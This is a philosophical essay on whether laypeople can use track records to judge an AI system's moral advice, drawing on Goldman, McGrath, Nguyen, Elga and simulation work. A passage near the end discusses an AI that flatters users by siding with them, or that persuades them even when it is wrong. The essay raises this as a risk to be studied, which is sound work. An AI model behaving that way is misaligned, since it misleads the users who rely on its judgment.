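# Track record as a cue for trusting an AI system's moral judgment

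## What a track record is and why moral judgment makes one hard to keep

A track record is a set of an adviser's past answers, each marked right or wrong. People use the track records of weather forecasters, surgeons and mechanics to decide whom to believe, even when they know nothing about meteorology, surgery or brakes. Marking the answers requires an answer key, or ground truth, such as whether it rained or whether the car now stops. AI systems have long records of this kind in programming and mathematics, but they also give moral advice. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that people increasingly ask them personal and normative questions. Many of these questions have no agreed answer key, so the AI's answers are hard to mark right or wrong.

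Suppose a woman promised her father years ago that he would never live in a nursing home. He now has dementia and falls often. She asks an AI system whether breaking the promise would be wrong, and expects it to say either that she must keep her word or that the choice is hers. The system answers that keeping the promise would be wrong because her teenage son, who sits up with her father most nights, has the stronger claim on her. She had not considered this, and even after rereading the reasons she cannot tell whether they are good. Should she accept the answer?

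She is a layperson here, or novice, meaning someone who cannot use her own knowledge of a field to judge an adviser's answers. In morality this is a matter of degree, since nearly every adult can judge some answers (that torturing people for fun is wrong, say) but not others. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish people who change their minds after weighing an adviser's reasons from people who defer. Deference means adopting a conclusion because the adviser holds it, without seeing for oneself why it is right. A good track record might justify deference, but she would have little need of one if the reasons had convinced her.

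Some developers also hope for surprising answers. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic hopes that where Claude "sees further and more truly than we do", it can help people see better. But to the person who receives it, such an answer may look exactly like one from a model with faulty judgment.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, described the woman's predicament in general terms for human advisers. Two putative experts disagree, and a novice who has no usable opinion in their field must decide which to believe. Goldman compares her to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. These are independent checks, which test an adviser's reliability without using the kind of judgment being tested. Goldman asks whether similar checks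 exist for advisers who offer knowledge and reasoning.

He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

Hearing experts argue helps a novice less than one would expect. A novice who cannot assess the premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman counts this as an inconclusive sign of expertise and warns that a polished speaker can seem expert without being one. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. The worry is worse with a language model, because it can easily produce a fluent rebuttal, usually for either side.

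Goldman uses a short calculation to show that a second adviser's agreement adds evidence only if that adviser is at least partly independent of the first. When expert X endorses a disputed claim H, the novice should multiply her odds on H by the ratio P(X endorses H, if H is true) / P(X endorses H, if H is false). If Y endorses H as well, she multiplies again by the chance that Y agrees with X when H is true, divided by the chance that Y agrees with X when H is false. If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both chances are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same holds for a disciple who follows X only 40% of the time, provided he is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Chatbots trained on much the same text may come close to this, in which case asking four of them is little better than asking one.

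A novice who relies on an adviser's credentials must still decide whether to trust whoever awarded them, and in ethics the awarding body would need the knowledge that the novice lacks. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* records the view that moral experts may exist even if ordinary people can't identify them. Some philosophers call fields with no outside test of expertise "cognitive islands". Evidence of bias is easier to find. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The woman can likewise consider who sells the chatbot, though an unbiased adviser can still give bad advice.

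### Claims that become checkable

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get about which expert to trust. He starts with the objection that a novice would seem to need the knowledge she lacks to check whether an expert's past answers were right.

Goldman replies that whether a novice can check a claim depends on when and where she encounters it. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether this is true, but an ordinary person in Santa Fe on that day can check by looking up. Goldman calls the statement esoteric from the earlier position and exoteric from the later one. If somebody keeps making statements that are esoteric at the time and later turn out to be true, the novice can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, without ever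 learning what it is.

Novices can check repairs in the same way. They cannot say which treatment will restore a broken air conditioner or a sick body, but they can see whether the machine or patient recovers faster than untreated ones do. Luck is a poor explanation of repeated success, because a doctor chooses the right drug from tens of thousands. Once novices have verified a few experts, they can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or rate highly. But Goldman acknowledges that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to research the witnesses' histories.

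Levy agrees that such records sometimes help, but thinks they do so in fewer cases than it seems. New brake pads that grip well are evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not good evidence that the old ones needed replacing. To check that, a customer would want something like a wide sample of drivers, randomly assigned to mechanics.

Moral advice is much more like the mechanic's recommendation than like the repair. If the woman moves her father into a home, she will find out whether he settles in, but she won't learn from that whether she should have moved him.

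### The factual and evaluative parts of a moral question

Some of her questions do have answers that can be checked, such as how likely her father is to break a hip if he stays, or whether the broken nights will make her son fail his exams. Larger questions can be divided the same way. Whether a policy will cause deaths is a factual question, separate from the moral question of whether adopting it is wrong given those deaths.

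Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined a phone app that answers moral questions and distinguished ways a person might rely on it or on a human adviser. In empirical moral deference, someone accepts that eating meat is wrong on the word of a person who knows more about markets or animal pain. Howell finds nothing obviously wrong with this, since the expertise is about facts. In derivative deference, someone asks a priest how to weigh honesty against honoring her parents, when she and the priest hold both values. The priest serves as a sort of moral calculator. In foundational deference, the asker takes on a value she did not have before.

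Howell finds derivative deference somewhat troubling and foundational deference the most troubling. The advice also gets harder to score in roughly that order. Events can settle a factual forecast, and a moral calculation can at least be judged against the values the asker already holds, but neither check is available for a new value. The woman's case is awkward because she may not know whether the system applied her own values better than she had or applied different ones.

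Even the factual part of a moral question can be harder to settle than whether someone predicted an eclipse correctly. Levy gives the example of the COVID lockdowns, which probably prevented many deaths and probably also did economic and psychological harm, in amounts that experts still dispute. Experts also haven't settled how the 2008 recession affected mortality, even though mortality is one of the easiest outcomes to measure. One estimate attributes more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries to the recession, and another attributes at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America to it, yet there is also evidence that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession. A track record built from the factual parts of moral questions would therefore have gaps, and these would probably be widest where the stakes are highest.

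The American pragmatist John Dewey thought that the evaluative part could become exoteric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that he saw a value judgment as a kind of prediction that if you act in a certain way, certain consequences will follow and you will value them. You test the judgment by acting on it. The entry's example is a lactose-intolerant person deciding what to do about ice cream. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) applies the method to the experiments with free labor after slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. Anderson argues that in every case, the freed people's participation led to more freedom than the a priori arguments of many white abolitionists would have established. On this account, people learned something moral from the experiments, partly because those with the most at stake helped interpret them.

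This is a serious proposal, but it only partly solves the problem. We can check whether people value an arrangement after living under it, but the experiment has to assume that their valuing it makes it right. People get used to bad arrangements, and those who would object may have no voice (the father with dementia may be one of them). Anderson's insistence that all affected parties take part only makes sense if an experiment in living can give the wrong result when some are excluded. Such experiments are also slow. A society takes years to run one, while a chatbot gives many moral answers in a minute.

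The moral case therefore differs from the one that writers on trust in AI usually start with. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), for instance, asks when people should rationally defer to AI systems, particularly systems more accurate than human experts. That assumes somebody can measure accuracy. There is no such measurement for evaluative answers, so a usable record would have to consist of something else.

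### Three candidate records

Three substitutes for a track record of moral judgment look plausible enough to examine: reliability on checkable tasks, agreement with later moral opinion, and well-calibrated uncertainty. For each, someone must be able to score it, a good score must bear on moral reliability, and a layperson must be able to understand the score.

A task is checkable if a non-expert can verify the result, either directly or through a procedure they trust. For example, a layperson who can't follow the work can still see whether a program crashes or whether a proof-checker accepts a proof. Performance on these tasks is easy to score, and the only doubt is whether it is relevant to moral judgment. Proving theorems shows that a system can reason, which moral questions require, but a brilliant mathematician may still give terrible advice about a promise to a dying parent.

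Retrospective agreement, a match between a past moral judgment and what most people later came to accept, is closer to the subject. For example, some people in the eighteenth century condemned slavery when many around them accepted it, and most people now think they were right. Such agreement is the nearest thing morality has to checking a prediction by observation. A layperson can read such a record easily, perhaps too easily, since she belongs to the public whose opinion sets the standard. Whether the record is evidence of reliability depends on whether moral opinion tends to move toward the truth. A chatbot's current verdicts also can't be scored this way yet, because later opinion hasn't formed.

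An adviser is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Anthropic's constitution lists calibration among the properties it wants Claude to have. A calibrated moral adviser would be very useful to the woman, who could rely on its confident answers and treat its hesitant ones as ideas to consider. But checking how often the 80% answers are right requires an answer key, so evaluative questions raise the same problem as before. An adviser can also be calibrated without knowing the answers. If half the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are yes, an adviser who says "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but no help. A layperson also can't judge calibration from a single reply, because she sees only a confident tone or a number and would need many scored answers to know how far to trust either.

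### How much a record is worth

Whether a record bears on moral reliability is a matter of degree, and the likelihood ratio measures the degree. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the adviser is reliable than if the adviser is not. Goldman's calculation about gurus and disciples uses the same quantity. The rule for updating is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

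Suppose the woman starts at even odds that the system is reliable on hard moral questions, and then learns that it has an excellent record on some checkable task. If 90% of reliable moral advisers would have such a record, and 80% of unreliable ones would too, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Her odds go from 1 to 1 to 1.125 to 1, which is a probability of 1.125 / 2.125, or about 53%, barely more than the 50% she started with. If only 10% of unreliable advisers would have the record, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the probability rises to 90%. The system's record is the same in both cases, so the difference in her trust comes entirely from how often unreliable advisers achieve it.

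A record that most advisers share can still help rule some out. In the 90-and-80 case, if a system lacked the record, the likelihood ratio would be 0.1 / 0.2 and her trust would fall from 50% to about 33%, a much larger change than the three points she gained from its presence. More records of this kind help only to the extent that they are independent. Ten of them, each with a ratio of 1.125 and independent of the rest once the adviser's reliability is fixed, would raise her trust from 50% to about 76%. If all ten measure one underlying skill, so that any system with one has the other nine, her trust stays at 53%.

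The hard part is finding out what share of unreliable advisers have the record. With weather forecasters, one could sort them into good and bad by the accuracy of their forecasts, then count how many of the bad ones hold, say, a doctorate. Sorting moral advisers by reliability would require the missing ground truth. Any estimate of the share therefore has to rest on a theory of which abilities go together, and people's theories differ.

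In *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether there is a "natural abstraction" of good, one participant reports having held two such theories. The earlier one was that an AI system superhuman in every cognitive domain would also be superhuman at morality. The later one was that a system can have strategic ability without moral ability, and the participant took AlphaZero, a game-playing program, as strong evidence for it. The participant now finds the behavior of recent models "vastly more likely" under the earlier theory. This has the right form for likelihood reasoning. But the behavior is that the models seem to have grasped what it means to be good. An observer needs moral judgment to recognize that, and moral judgment is what the woman was asking the system for.

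## Philosophical arguments about whether a non-expert can score moral advice

In Goldman's example, a novice who can't follow an astronomer's reasoning can still check whether a predicted eclipse occurs. Most of the philosophers discussed here doubt that she could check a moral adviser so simply. Their arguments differ, and some rule out much less than others.

### Two arguments for pessimism

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi set out what he called the credentials problem for moral expertise. He took a moral expert to be someone who very reliably gives correct moral advice, and he allowed that such people might exist and might recognize one another. The difficulty is for everyone else:

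1. To benefit from moral experts, a person must be able to identify them.
2. To identify them, she must be able to tell whether their advice on hard cases is correct.
3. Only moral experts can tell this.
4. Moral experts do not need other people's expertise.
5. So the people who need a moral expert cannot identify one, and the people who can identify one have no need of one.

Cholbi doesn't think it helps to examine an adviser's reasons as well as the advice. The problem, as Nguyen explains in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, is that fake experts will offer bad moral reasons, and it takes moral expertise to tell those from good ones. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, later argued that expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If he is right, judging an adviser's expertise also requires checking whether the adviser knows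 that theory, which a novice can't do.

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, published an argument in 2008 that looks much the same. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, and Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, both quote versions of it:

1. It is easiest to identify experts when there is an independent check on who gets things right, and the check is not itself very controversial.
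2. Morality has no such check. Anyone who marks an adviser's answers to controversial moral questions must use her own moral reasoning to do it.
3. So clear evidence that somebody has unusually good moral judgment is hard to come by.

McGrath argues that for moral judgment "we possess no analogue to an eye exam". An optician can find out who is short-sighted without taking a side in an argument about what is on the horizon. She gave two more examples when Pierson and Gibert interviewed her for *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. You can compare two weather apps by going outside, and two cobblers by wearing their shoes, whatever theories of shoemaking they hold. You have no similar test when a utilitarian and a Kantian give you opposite advice.

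McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, considers why asking someone else what is right seems stranger than asking a geographer about rivers. This is a puzzle for people who believe in objective moral facts. If some of these facts are hard to discover, we would expect some people to know more of them than others do, and asking those people should seem just as normal as asking the geographer. McGrath thinks the difficulty of identifying moral experts is part of the explanation.

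McGrath's conclusion is weaker than Cholbi's, since she says that evidence is hard to get, while he says that novices can't get it at all. Nguyen points out that they also have different aims. Cholbi asks whether one person could have a good private reason to trust an adviser, while McGrath asks for a test that everyone could accept and use to settle a dispute, which Nguyen calls a public license. The woman who made the promise to her father might have excellent private reasons to trust an aunt's judgment, but they won't persuade a brother who thinks the aunt is a fool.

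A public license matters more for an AI system than for an aunt, because one system may advise both sides of a quarrel or a whole hospital. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) contrast moral disagreement with a disagreement between two dermatologists about whether a mole is cancerous, which a biopsy can settle. They note that people can also accept a decision for political reasons without believing it is correct, as they do when they accept an election their candidate lost. Such reasons might justify a hospital in using a system, but they would not give the woman a reason to believe its advice.

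### Fields with no outside test

Nguyen sorts fields by whether outsiders can test the people who work in them. Anyone can test a self-described axe-thrower by asking them to hit a target. Outsiders can't judge an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, so they have reason to trust the profession and its licenses. In other fields, which Nguyen calls subtle, an outsider can't tell good work from bad. Particle physics is probably one of these. But nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor works, so people can extend some of their trust in the engineers to the physicists.

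A cognitive island is a field that has no test that non-experts can use and no link to another field that has one. Nguyen thinks morality is probably a cognitive island, though he doesn't try to prove it. An immoral person would not recognize good moral advice as good, and no other field seems to depend on moral results the way reactors depend on physics.

A subtle field can become easier for non-experts to judge. Nguyen gave number theory as one example of a subtle field because he couldn't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. Proof-checking software is changing that, but it works only because mathematicians agree on the axioms and on what follows from them, whereas many moral disputes are about the axioms.

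McGrath thinks morality differs from other fields only in degree. If unjust societies tend to suffer unrest, unrest is some evidence of injustice. And if moral theorists all came to agree after a breakthrough, outsiders might be able to tell who the experts were. Both points are fair, but neither would help a non-expert much in scoring a single piece of advice about one nursing home.

Goldman's other sources of evidence don't solve the problem either. In 2012 the philosopher Martin Hoffmann applied criteria like Goldman's to moral experts and found that outsiders can't use any of them to identify such experts. He still thought that moral experts could do useful work on ethics committees.

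Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher, has proposed that moral experts are people who reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, are well informed about the facts and have time to reflect. McGrath replies that any undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify. Philosophy professors meet these criteria far more fully and still contradict one another, so some of them must be wrong despite their credentials. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries and reports that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they differ on what it consists of. A novice can learn from this that philosophers believe in moral expertise, but not whether they have it.

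Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues that philosophers get enough feedback on the quality of their intuitions. But if the feedback comes from other philosophers, a novice can use it only if she already trusts them.

### How a partly competent person can find a better judge

Nguyen rejects Cholbi's fourth premise. Musicians often ask other musicians for advice, and doctors consult other doctors. Cholbi's third premise also requires people to be either experts or helpless, but hardly anyone is a complete beginner in morality. Most people judge some moral questions well, and they can use that judgment to find advisers for the questions they judge badly.

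In the case Nguyen calls Faster, he and his friend Samantha nearly always agree once both have thought a matter through, but she takes moments and he takes a month. A student has plagiarized and claims not to have understood how citation works, and Nguyen must decide at once whether to report it to the dean. Samantha thinks the student should get another chance. Nguyen defers to her because he expects that he would reach the same answer in a month, though he doesn't believe she knows more than he does.

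In Blind Spot, Nguyen knows that he often misjudges what is racially offensive. His friend Jed judges well on the moral matters that both of them can assess, and is not prone to overreact. Jed tells him that his Day of the Dead costume for Halloween is insensitive. Nguyen can't see the problem, but goes as Thor instead. Jed's record covers other moral questions, so it is useful here only if people who judge well on those also tend to judge well about race. That inference is much safer than one from proving theorems to keeping promises, but it can still fail, since a person can be scrupulously fair about money and prejudiced against foreigners.

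If Nguyen scores advisers by whether they agree with him, he must count every disagreement as their mistake, so an adviser can at best equal his score.

Nguyen answers with a case called Challenger. An academic adviser, Scott, keeps producing arguments against Nguyen's considered views. On reflection, Nguyen usually finds them better than his own and changes his mind. Nguyen assesses each argument himself, but Scott keeps finding them, which is evidence that Scott is the better judge. In a similar case, Explainer, a friend shares Nguyen's moral intuitions but can explain them far better than he can.

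The philosopher Julia Driver suggests more generally that we can identify a moral expert as we would an art expert, by how convincing we find their explanations. Goldman's warning about polished speakers applies here too, and Nguyen notes that Driver has also observed that seeming intelligent does not correlate well with moral expertise.

McGrath offers something closer to a track record. Suppose you have usually come round to a friend's view in past moral disagreements after "further reflection, experience, or discussion". McGrath thinks that if this happens often enough, it may become reasonable to believe the friend is more likely to be right where you still disagree. Enoch (2014), in *A Defense of Moral Deference*, supports deferring to such an adviser. He argues that we ought to minimize the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal. If somebody else is more likely to be right,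 insisting on your own view puts other people's interests at avoidable risk.

A person can build a real track record for an adviser by listing their past disagreements and judging, by her current views, who was right in each. This works if her later views are better than her earlier ones, which people generally believe about themselves. But a recruit to a cult also comes to accept the leader's views one after another, and would rate the leader's judgment highly by the same method.

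### Bad judges pick bad advisers

Nguyen accepts this limitation. His cases work for people whose moral judgment is already roughly sound, but someone with bad judgment can follow the same steps and end up worse. In one of his examples, a man who admires pick-up artists chooses moral guides who encourage him to lie and manipulate for sex. Their approval then strengthens the outlook that led him to choose them. Similarly, a more articulate racist can play Scott's role for an angry racist.

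A person risks what Nguyen calls a runaway personal echo chamber when she relies on advisers to check her beliefs, uses those same beliefs to choose the advisers, and has no independent way to notice that either has failed. This can happen even if she is neither lazy nor closed-minded and nobody is deceiving her, whereas the echo chambers of partisan media, on the usual account, depend on somebody's bad behavior. Bad moral advice may produce no failure as noticeable as a car that won't start after a bad repair, so she may notice only that more and more of the people she respects agree with her.

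Nguyen considers whether a person whose judgment may be faulty could avoid the problem by listening to everyone equally. He discusses computer models, by the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner, of communities whose members do roughly this. The communities reached true beliefs only when Baumgaertner assumed that people's confidence went along with being correct. Without that assumption, the process favored the most entrenched beliefs. So refusing to choose advisers isn't enough to fix the problem, and choosing them requires the judgment that may be faulty.

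### Why it is hard to score a moral opponent

In 2007 the philosopher Adam Elga explained in more detail why it is a mistake to score an adviser by one's own verdicts. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races without learning the official results, and at the start you think you are equally good at it. Each time you disagree, you give your own verdict a little extra weight and are 70% confident that you are right. After 20 disagreements, if your chances of being right in each are independent, you should be about 95% confident that you were right in most of them. You would then have strong evidence that you are the better judge just from comparing your friend's answers with your own, which Elga reasonably calls absurd.

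He concludes that you should assess an adviser while setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed question. This is easy in arithmetic. If you and a friend get different answers to a long multiplication, you can ignore both answers and compare how often you have each got such sums right.

Elga then considers Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Ann can try to set aside her reasoning about abortion and ask how good a judge Beth is. But they have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion even before considering her arguments.

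Elga argues that if Ann also sets aside the connected questions, as seems fairer, there is no longer any fact about what she thinks of Beth's moral judgment. We can set aside gossip about an acquaintance and still say what we think of her, but we can't do the same with our belief that the Earth exists, because too much else we believe depends on it. Ann's views about souls, rights and the other connected questions are similarly tied to everything she believes about good moral judgment.

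Ann may know that Beth is excellent at mathematics and a shrewd critic of films. Elga argues that to use this knowledge in judging Beth's ethical reasoning, Ann would need a view about which abilities go with good ethical reasoning, and that view is itself part of her ethical outlook. This argument is especially relevant to AI systems. A utilitarian may think that skill with numbers matters a great deal in ethics, while someone who thinks ethics is mainly about compassion may think it matters little. The two could reasonably draw different conclusions about an AI system's moral advice from the same mathematics scores, because they would assign different likelihood ratios to that evidence.

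The argument applies only when people disagree about many related questions. If Ann and Beth shared most of their outlook and disagreed only about abortion and a few questions close to it, Elga thinks Ann might well have to give Beth's view significant weight. The woman with the promise could ask her AI system about neighboring questions, such as what adult children owe their parents, or when changed circumstances release someone from a promise. If she finds almost all of its answers sensible, its unexpected answer about her father deserves more attention than it would by itself. She can't score the system this way if she disagrees with most of its answers, which might happen because its moral judgment is much better than hers.

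### Whether anyone needs an independent check

Sliwa thinks it is a mistake to demand a check on an adviser's moral judgment that doesn't itself use moral judgment. People can't check their own moral judgment that way either, so the lack of such a check gives them no reason to rely on themselves instead of the adviser. Sliwa adds that people trust each other's eyesight and mathematics, although they can test eyesight only by using their senses and mathematics only by doing more mathematics.

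Sliwa also rejects McGrath's way of picking experts. Nobody chooses a doctor by grading her answers to controversial medical questions, because the questions would not be controversial if anyone could grade the answers. On Sliwa's view, a person needs only a reason to think that the adviser is reliable on the matter at hand. One reason is that the adviser has no stake in it. Sliwa describes a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. The couple will have to cover any shortfall themselves, so a disinterested friend is probably a better judge. Another reason is that the adviser has had practice. Someone who grew up with many siblings may notice unfairness that an only child would miss, much as an experienced doctor sees more in an X-ray.

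The comparison with one's own judgment is a good reply to the claim that thinking for yourself is the safe choice. It is less useful to a novice choosing between advisers, because it shows only that she is no worse off with an adviser than without one. The comparison with eyesight is also weaker than it looks. People mostly agree about what they see and can check a doubtful report by moving closer or touching the object, but they most want a track record for moral questions on which opinions conflict.

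Sliwa largely concedes this last point. She says that if distinguished experts disagree about whether a painting you bought is a Monet, you can't settle the question by believing one of them, because you can't tell which is right. Likewise, you can't settle whether eating meat is wrong by believing a friend. Her defense therefore works well for everyday moral advice but hardly applies to advice on controversial questions.

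Philosophers disagree about how far to follow an adviser who has earned trust. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that if an authority is right more often than you are, you should let its verdict replace your own reasoning. If you sometimes overrule it after weighing its verdict against your own view, you will keep making mistakes at your old rate in those cases. Lackey objects that this would leave you unable to reject anything outrageous. If a pastor you regard as a moral authority told you that women are morally inferior to men, you would have to put aside all your evidence to the contrary. Sliwa gives a medical example, in which a trusted doctor prescribes a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. In both cases, what you already know would let you reject the advice. But people who reject whatever they find outrageous would also reject some advice that was right, as many slaveholders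 would have rejected an adviser who told them slavery was wrong.

### Judging advice by how people's lives go

Riaz (2021) proposes an independent check that most of this literature overlooks, which is to look at what happens to people after they act on moral advice. Others can often see the results. Suppose a man follows an elder's advice about a family quarrel, and his life gets noticeably better over the next few months, though nothing else important in it has changed. Onlookers who know the family and have an ordinary understanding of people can infer that the advice was probably correct. If a high proportion of the elder's advice turns out this way, they can infer that the elder has moral knowledge, because this best explains the record.

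The onlookers must use some moral judgment of their own. Riaz says this judgment is too elementary to make the expert unnecessary, which seems right for many cases. A person can tell that a household is happier even if they couldn't have said beforehand what would make it happier. Goldman's novice judges an air conditioner repair in the same way.

The inference can fail when the right act harms the person who does it. For example, a nurse learns that a surgeon is falsifying records, and her adviser tells her to report it. She does, loses her job, and her former colleagues stop speaking to her. By Riaz's method, the advice scores poorly, and advice to keep quiet would have scored higher.

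Scoring advisers over many cases by whether their advice leaves the advisee better off could favor the wrong adviser. Suppose that in 70 of 100 cases the right act also leaves the advisee better off, and in the other 30 it leaves her worse off. An adviser who is right every time would score 70%, while one who always recommends whatever is best for the advisee would score 100% despite giving wrong advice in 30 cases.

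Riaz accepts that what is good for a person and what is morally good often differ. The method depends on what the neighbors can observe, and they could not observe that the nurse is better off in spite of everything, even if some ancient Greek moralists were right that acting well is itself part of a good life.

A better fix is to count everyone the advice affects, including the surgeon's patients. The nurse's adviser then scores well if the falsified records were endangering patients. But in many cases some people gain and others lose. If the woman's father is miserable in a care home, while her son sleeps at night and passes his exams, somebody must decide how much the father's misery counts against the son's gains. She had asked the system for help with that decision. Counting gains and losses also leaves out the promise, unless the scorer has already decided that a broken promise matters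 in itself.

People can use feedback to identify an adviser whose advice regularly ruins people for no one's benefit, but they can't use it to tell which of two advisers has the better view of how much people should sacrifice for one another. The cautious adviser will tend to look wiser on that question than she is.

### When the adviser is an AI system

Some of these arguments change when the adviser is a machine. MedEthEx was an early attempt to automate moral expertise. As Schuster and Kilov describe it, a medical ethicist trains the program by giving verdicts on sample cases. The program then predicts that ethicist's verdicts on new ones, so anyone who wants to trust it must first decide whether to trust the ethicist. It needs a single verdict for every training case, so it can't learn from two ethicists who disagree.

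Current language models learn from far more people, and they meet Singer's criteria for expertise better than most humans do. They can explain the ethical theories, recall a great many facts, usually spot a fallacy, and work on a question for as long as someone will pay for. McGrath's reply to Singer applies equally to these models, because people who meet the criteria still disagree.

Nguyen's and Driver's methods benefit most when the adviser is an AI system rather than a person. The woman can question the system about a moral problem for much longer than a friend would tolerate. She can describe 50 cases on which she is sure of her view and check whether the system judges them as she does. She can also ask it to explain a judgment, object to the explanation, and object to its reply. She could collect as many verdicts from it in a weekend as Samantha and Jed gave over the years in which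 they earned their reputations.

Unlimited conversation also makes the evidence easier to spoil. Suppose a non-expert and the system disagree 20 times, and the system is right in half of those disagreements. Suppose also that it persuades her 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. She would then come round to its view in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75% of the disagreements, or 15 of the 20. By McGrath's test, the system would appear to be right three times out of four, although it was right only half the time. The test works better with a human friend, partly because people often change their minds months later, after experiences that did not involve the friend.

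The woman can partly correct for this by opening a new conversation and asking the system to argue for the opposite answer, which would be awkward to ask of a friend. If she finds that argument equally convincing, the fact that the first one convinced her was hardly evidence that it was right. She can also wait some weeks before marking each disagreement. Agreement needs similar care. If a system tends to side with whoever is talking to it, its agreement is no better evidence than a disciple's agreement with his guru. Such a system would easily lead a person whose judgment is already bad into Nguyen's echo chamber.

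Some of Sliwa's reasons for trusting an adviser apply to an AI system more clearly than others. The system has no stake in the inheritance and isn't distressed about the father, so it lacks the family's most obvious sources of bias. Its practice is harder to assess. It was trained on a great deal of writing about siblings but has never had one, and there is no settled view about whether such training is enough.

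Riaz's proposal is the hardest to apply to an AI system. Riaz's examples come from a fairly traditional community, where people know a good deal about each other's lives and advisers are usually acquaintances. The neighbors hear what the elder recommended and then watch what happens. A chatbot advises people in private, most of them don't know each other, and it normally isn't present when they act on its advice. The woman can't ask the last 100 people who broke a similar promise on its advice how they feel now. The company may also have replaced the model by the time the results of its advice are clear.

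Nguyen points out that people who share their lives with morally trustworthy friends can also take a little comfort from those friends' silence, because the friends would have spoken up if something looked wrong. An ordinary chatbot's silence doesn't offer this reassurance, because the chatbot has access only to what its user has typed.

An AI system's developer could make up for some of this by running trials of people who followed the system's advice, or by asking them a simple follow-up question six months later. Either method could cover far more cases than any village has seen, and a trial could include a comparison group. The developer would still have to decide whether a nurse who reported a surgeon and lost her job had been given bad advice.

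## Formal models of what a track record can show

Even if the scoring problem were solved, so that every answer an adviser had given was correctly marked right or wrong, it would still be hard to choose whom to trust. A community that relies on good records can end up trusting bad judges, a clean record can be too short or cover the wrong questions, and an adviser that knows it is being scored can change its answers in response.

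### What happens when everyone follows the best scorers

Huang's *Track Records* simulates a community of scientists who can all see one another's complete and correctly scored records. The simulated scientists, or agents, estimate how often a coin lands heads, which stands for any proportion a real scientist might estimate. The true proportion is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. In each round, every agent tosses the coin once and revises the probability it gives to each of these values.

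Her beliefs also imply a prediction about the next toss. If she divides her confidence equally between 0.2 and 0.4, she predicts a 30% chance of heads. Her score is 1 minus the squared error, so she gets 1 − (0.3 − 1)² = 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 1 − (0.3 − 0)² = 0.91 if it lands tails. Her track record is her average score across tosses. Everyone can see it, though nobody ever sees the coin's true value.

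Agents then combine their own evidence with what the best scorers believe:

new belief = c × (belief from own evidence) + (1 − c) × (average belief of informants)

The weight c varies from agent to agent, between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent's own tosses lead her to assign the true value a probability of 60%, but her informants assign it only 20% on average. If her c is 0.25, she ends up at 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. Agents also differ in how many informants they want. In a community of 30, an agent who listens to 20% of her colleagues consults the six with the best records. Finally, agents differ in skill, because some tend to make larger random errors than others when they learn from their tosses.

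Huang compared this community with one in which c is 1 for everybody. Agents in the second community still rank one another by track record but form their beliefs only from their own tosses. The agents who took testimony from the best scorers were less accurate on average than those who ignored testimony. Huang also measured how well an agent's standing, meaning how much the community sought her testimony, matched her accuracy. Averaged over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, the match was much weaker when agents followed the records. Standing would therefore have been a less reliable guide for an outsider who trusted the most respected scientist, even though every record was public and correct.

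After a few tosses, some poor judges have excellent records by luck, and the other agents move toward their beliefs. Once beliefs have converged, the agents' later scores barely differ. Huang gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and two agents who estimate 70% and 72%. Their expected scores differ by 0.02², or 0.0004 per toss. It would take about 8,400 tosses for that gap to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 84 if the second agent had said 50%. Huang acknowledges that finding the best judge matters less when everyone believes nearly the same thing, so the loss of accuracy is the more worrying result.

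When Huang's agents ignored one another's records until the 51st toss, their accuracy improved greatly once they began to listen. The agents' standing matched their accuracy as well as it did without testimony, at least until beliefs began to converge. Having half the agents choose informants at random helped only modestly, because some of them then listened to bad judges. Huang doubts that either remedy is practical, since data are often scarce and each scientist has good reason to prefer the best record available.

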